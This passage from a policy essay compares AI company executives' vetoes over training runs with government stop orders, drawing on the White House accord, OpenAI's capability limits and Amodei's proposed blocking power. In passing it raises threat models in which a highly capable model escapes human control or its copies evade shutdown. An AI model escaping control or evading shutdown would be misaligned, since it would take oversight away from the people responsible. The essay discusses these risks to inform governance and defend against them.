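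Each of these could give a veto holder better evidence, but none is a stop order. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into laws or regulations later (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

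Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. Without legal backing, its strongest sanction would probably be to expel a member or declare that the member had failed a standard. A company that valued its reputation might stop a run to avoid that, but a company outside the body would have no reason to. The members could sign contracts that let the body halt their runs, but an agreement among large competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law.

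Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in September that the government waive antitrust restrictions for frontier developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". His objection is reasonable because established developers could choose requirements that they already meet and newcomers could not afford, though Cohere could benefit if regulators kept larger rivals from setting standards together. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution thinks outside audits will remain "company-controlled" until developers settle their commitments and make them public. She also wants better science of measurement, because regulation would be weaker without it. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports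 both criticisms.

OpenAI went further on November 30, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that people need such limits to keep control. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a model that follows its developers' intentions could escape human control if it became much more capable than people can understand.

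The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits, and Infocom reports that it also leaves the role of governments open. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning runs, which OpenAI's vetoes cover, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools without making it better at predicting text. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

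### Amodei's proposed power to block training

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published a few hours before OpenAI released its proposal on November 30, set out five principles for a law on frontier developers. These principles are closer to a clinical hold than the other late-2026 proposals are.

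Under Amodei's proposal, companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model, started using one internally or released one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block its release, training or internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could also block a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds.

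He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors, with an exception for safety work. The agency could extend the period. Unlike a hold, the delay would start automatically, without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a clear procedure. A full law would need details that the FDA's rules already specify, including how long a company must wait for an answer and what it must show to resume. It would also need a legal trigger that works before the new model exists. A rule like the FDA's on missing information would help, because a regulator could block a run from starting until the developer had described its sandbox, monitoring and earlier results.

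Anthropic also said it moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters, and that it may delay pretraining further if progress is too slow. The company can still change its mind, since Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Measure | Who could stop something | What they could stop | Position by early December 2026 |
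|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | European Commission | Availability of a model in the EU; it can also demand safeguards | Enforceable |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody under the Act itself | Nothing; the state can seek penalties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody under the Act itself | Nothing; the state can seek penalties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Florida's motion | State court | Development of OpenAI models without outside approval | No ruling reported by late October |
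| White House accord | Only the companies themselves | Their own runs and releases | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Not specified | Models that pass a threshold without adequate safeguards | Proposal |
| Amodei's principles | Regulators | Release, training and internal use | Proposal |

### Objections to a government power

The Trump administration's main objection to strict rules is competition with China. Trump has warned that they could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state standards. An unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal that would create no new regulatory bodies and would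 override state AI laws. If Congress adopted it in that form, SB 53 might no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks, and a veto written into a framework would lose much of its legal force.

Amodei answers that tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would preserve the American lead and leave time for caution. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Such a law would suit Anthropic, which already does some of what he would require, but it would also let a regulator block the company's models.

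Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the lead is too short for this to work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowing down, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate one. If he is right about the time needed, a domestic stop order could prevent particular accidents but would not provide enough time to solve the underlying problem. It would still have been useful in the Hugging Face breach, which had nothing to do with China.

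Other critics doubt that regulators would know when to use the power. thezvi supports mandatory testing but worries that neither tests nor audits will have "teeth", and that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. Rodriguez likes independent checkpoints, at which a company must prove that it can control a model before making it more capable. But she points out that the checkpoints depend on the quality of the tests, and that by the time a model reaches one it may already be dangerous enough to be worth stealing or capable enough to escape. The same problems limit an executive's veto. A regulator might reduce them by requiring evidence before the run starts.

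### Where an order does better and where a veto does

An executive's veto is generally faster than a regulator's stop order. A reviewer at OpenAI can refuse a run on the day the evidence arrives, and the company's Control Room can then cut off a model within 35 seconds. The FDA can also act quickly, by telephone, but only because it has already studied the trial and has staff who understand it. A regulator that had to open an investigation or go to court would be far slower. OpenAI's September pause began and ended within 11 days, while Florida's request still had no reported ruling about a month after Uthmeier filed it.

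An executive also knows more about the particular run than a regulator does, at least at first. Regulators can narrow the gap if companies must report to them. During a drug trial, for example, a company must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused. Amodei's risk assessments and embedded evaluators could give an AI regulator some similar information. A regulator that saw reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

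A stop order's greatest advantage over a veto is that it can cover rival companies. Suppose three companies are considering the same dangerous kind of run, and only one has vetoes. The other two will go ahead however good that company's reviewers are. If a regulator has a 60% chance of recognising the danger, and stops every such run when it does, the chance that all three runs stop rises from zero to 60%. If the regulator instead judged each run independently, with the same 60% chance, it would stop both of the companies without vetoes only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Relying on a single judgement can therefore help a regulator that has to stop several companies, although it is a weakness among reviewers inside one company.

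A regulator has that advantage only within its jurisdiction. American regulators can't order a Chinese developer to stop, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover development that offers no service to the public. Florida's motion wouldn't even cover OpenAI's American rivals. A narrow order could also make matters worse if a less careful company took the lead, or if developers used it to justify the clauses that let them relax their safeguards when a rival does.

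A regulator's stop order is easier to enforce than an executive's veto if the penalty is large enough. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A chief executive who cancelled a colleague's veto might have to explain the decision to the board, but one who ignored a court order could be held in contempt. The regulator would still have to check that the company had stopped every copy of the model, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do at first in July.

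A regulator's stop order is more open to political misuse than an executive's veto. In October, Uthmeier was campaigning to keep his job, according to CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads*, so voters could reward him for taking on an unpopular company. His concerns may still have been sincere, and OpenAI's own staff had supplied much of his evidence. But a government could also halt a run because the company had criticised it, or allow a dangerous run because it wanted to stay ahead of China. Narrow legal grounds, written reasons and a quick appeal would make retaliatory halts harder. They would do little to prevent a government from allowing a dangerous run, because a regulator that never issues an order has nothing to justify in court. An executive could still veto that run, if willing to do so.

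A law could make the two powers support each other by requiring developers to tell the regulator about every veto and the reason for it. The flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, a compression tool, could have affected many other organisations. If a reviewer vetoed a run because of a similar flaw, the regulator could pause other companies' runs that used the same software until those companies had fixed the flaw.
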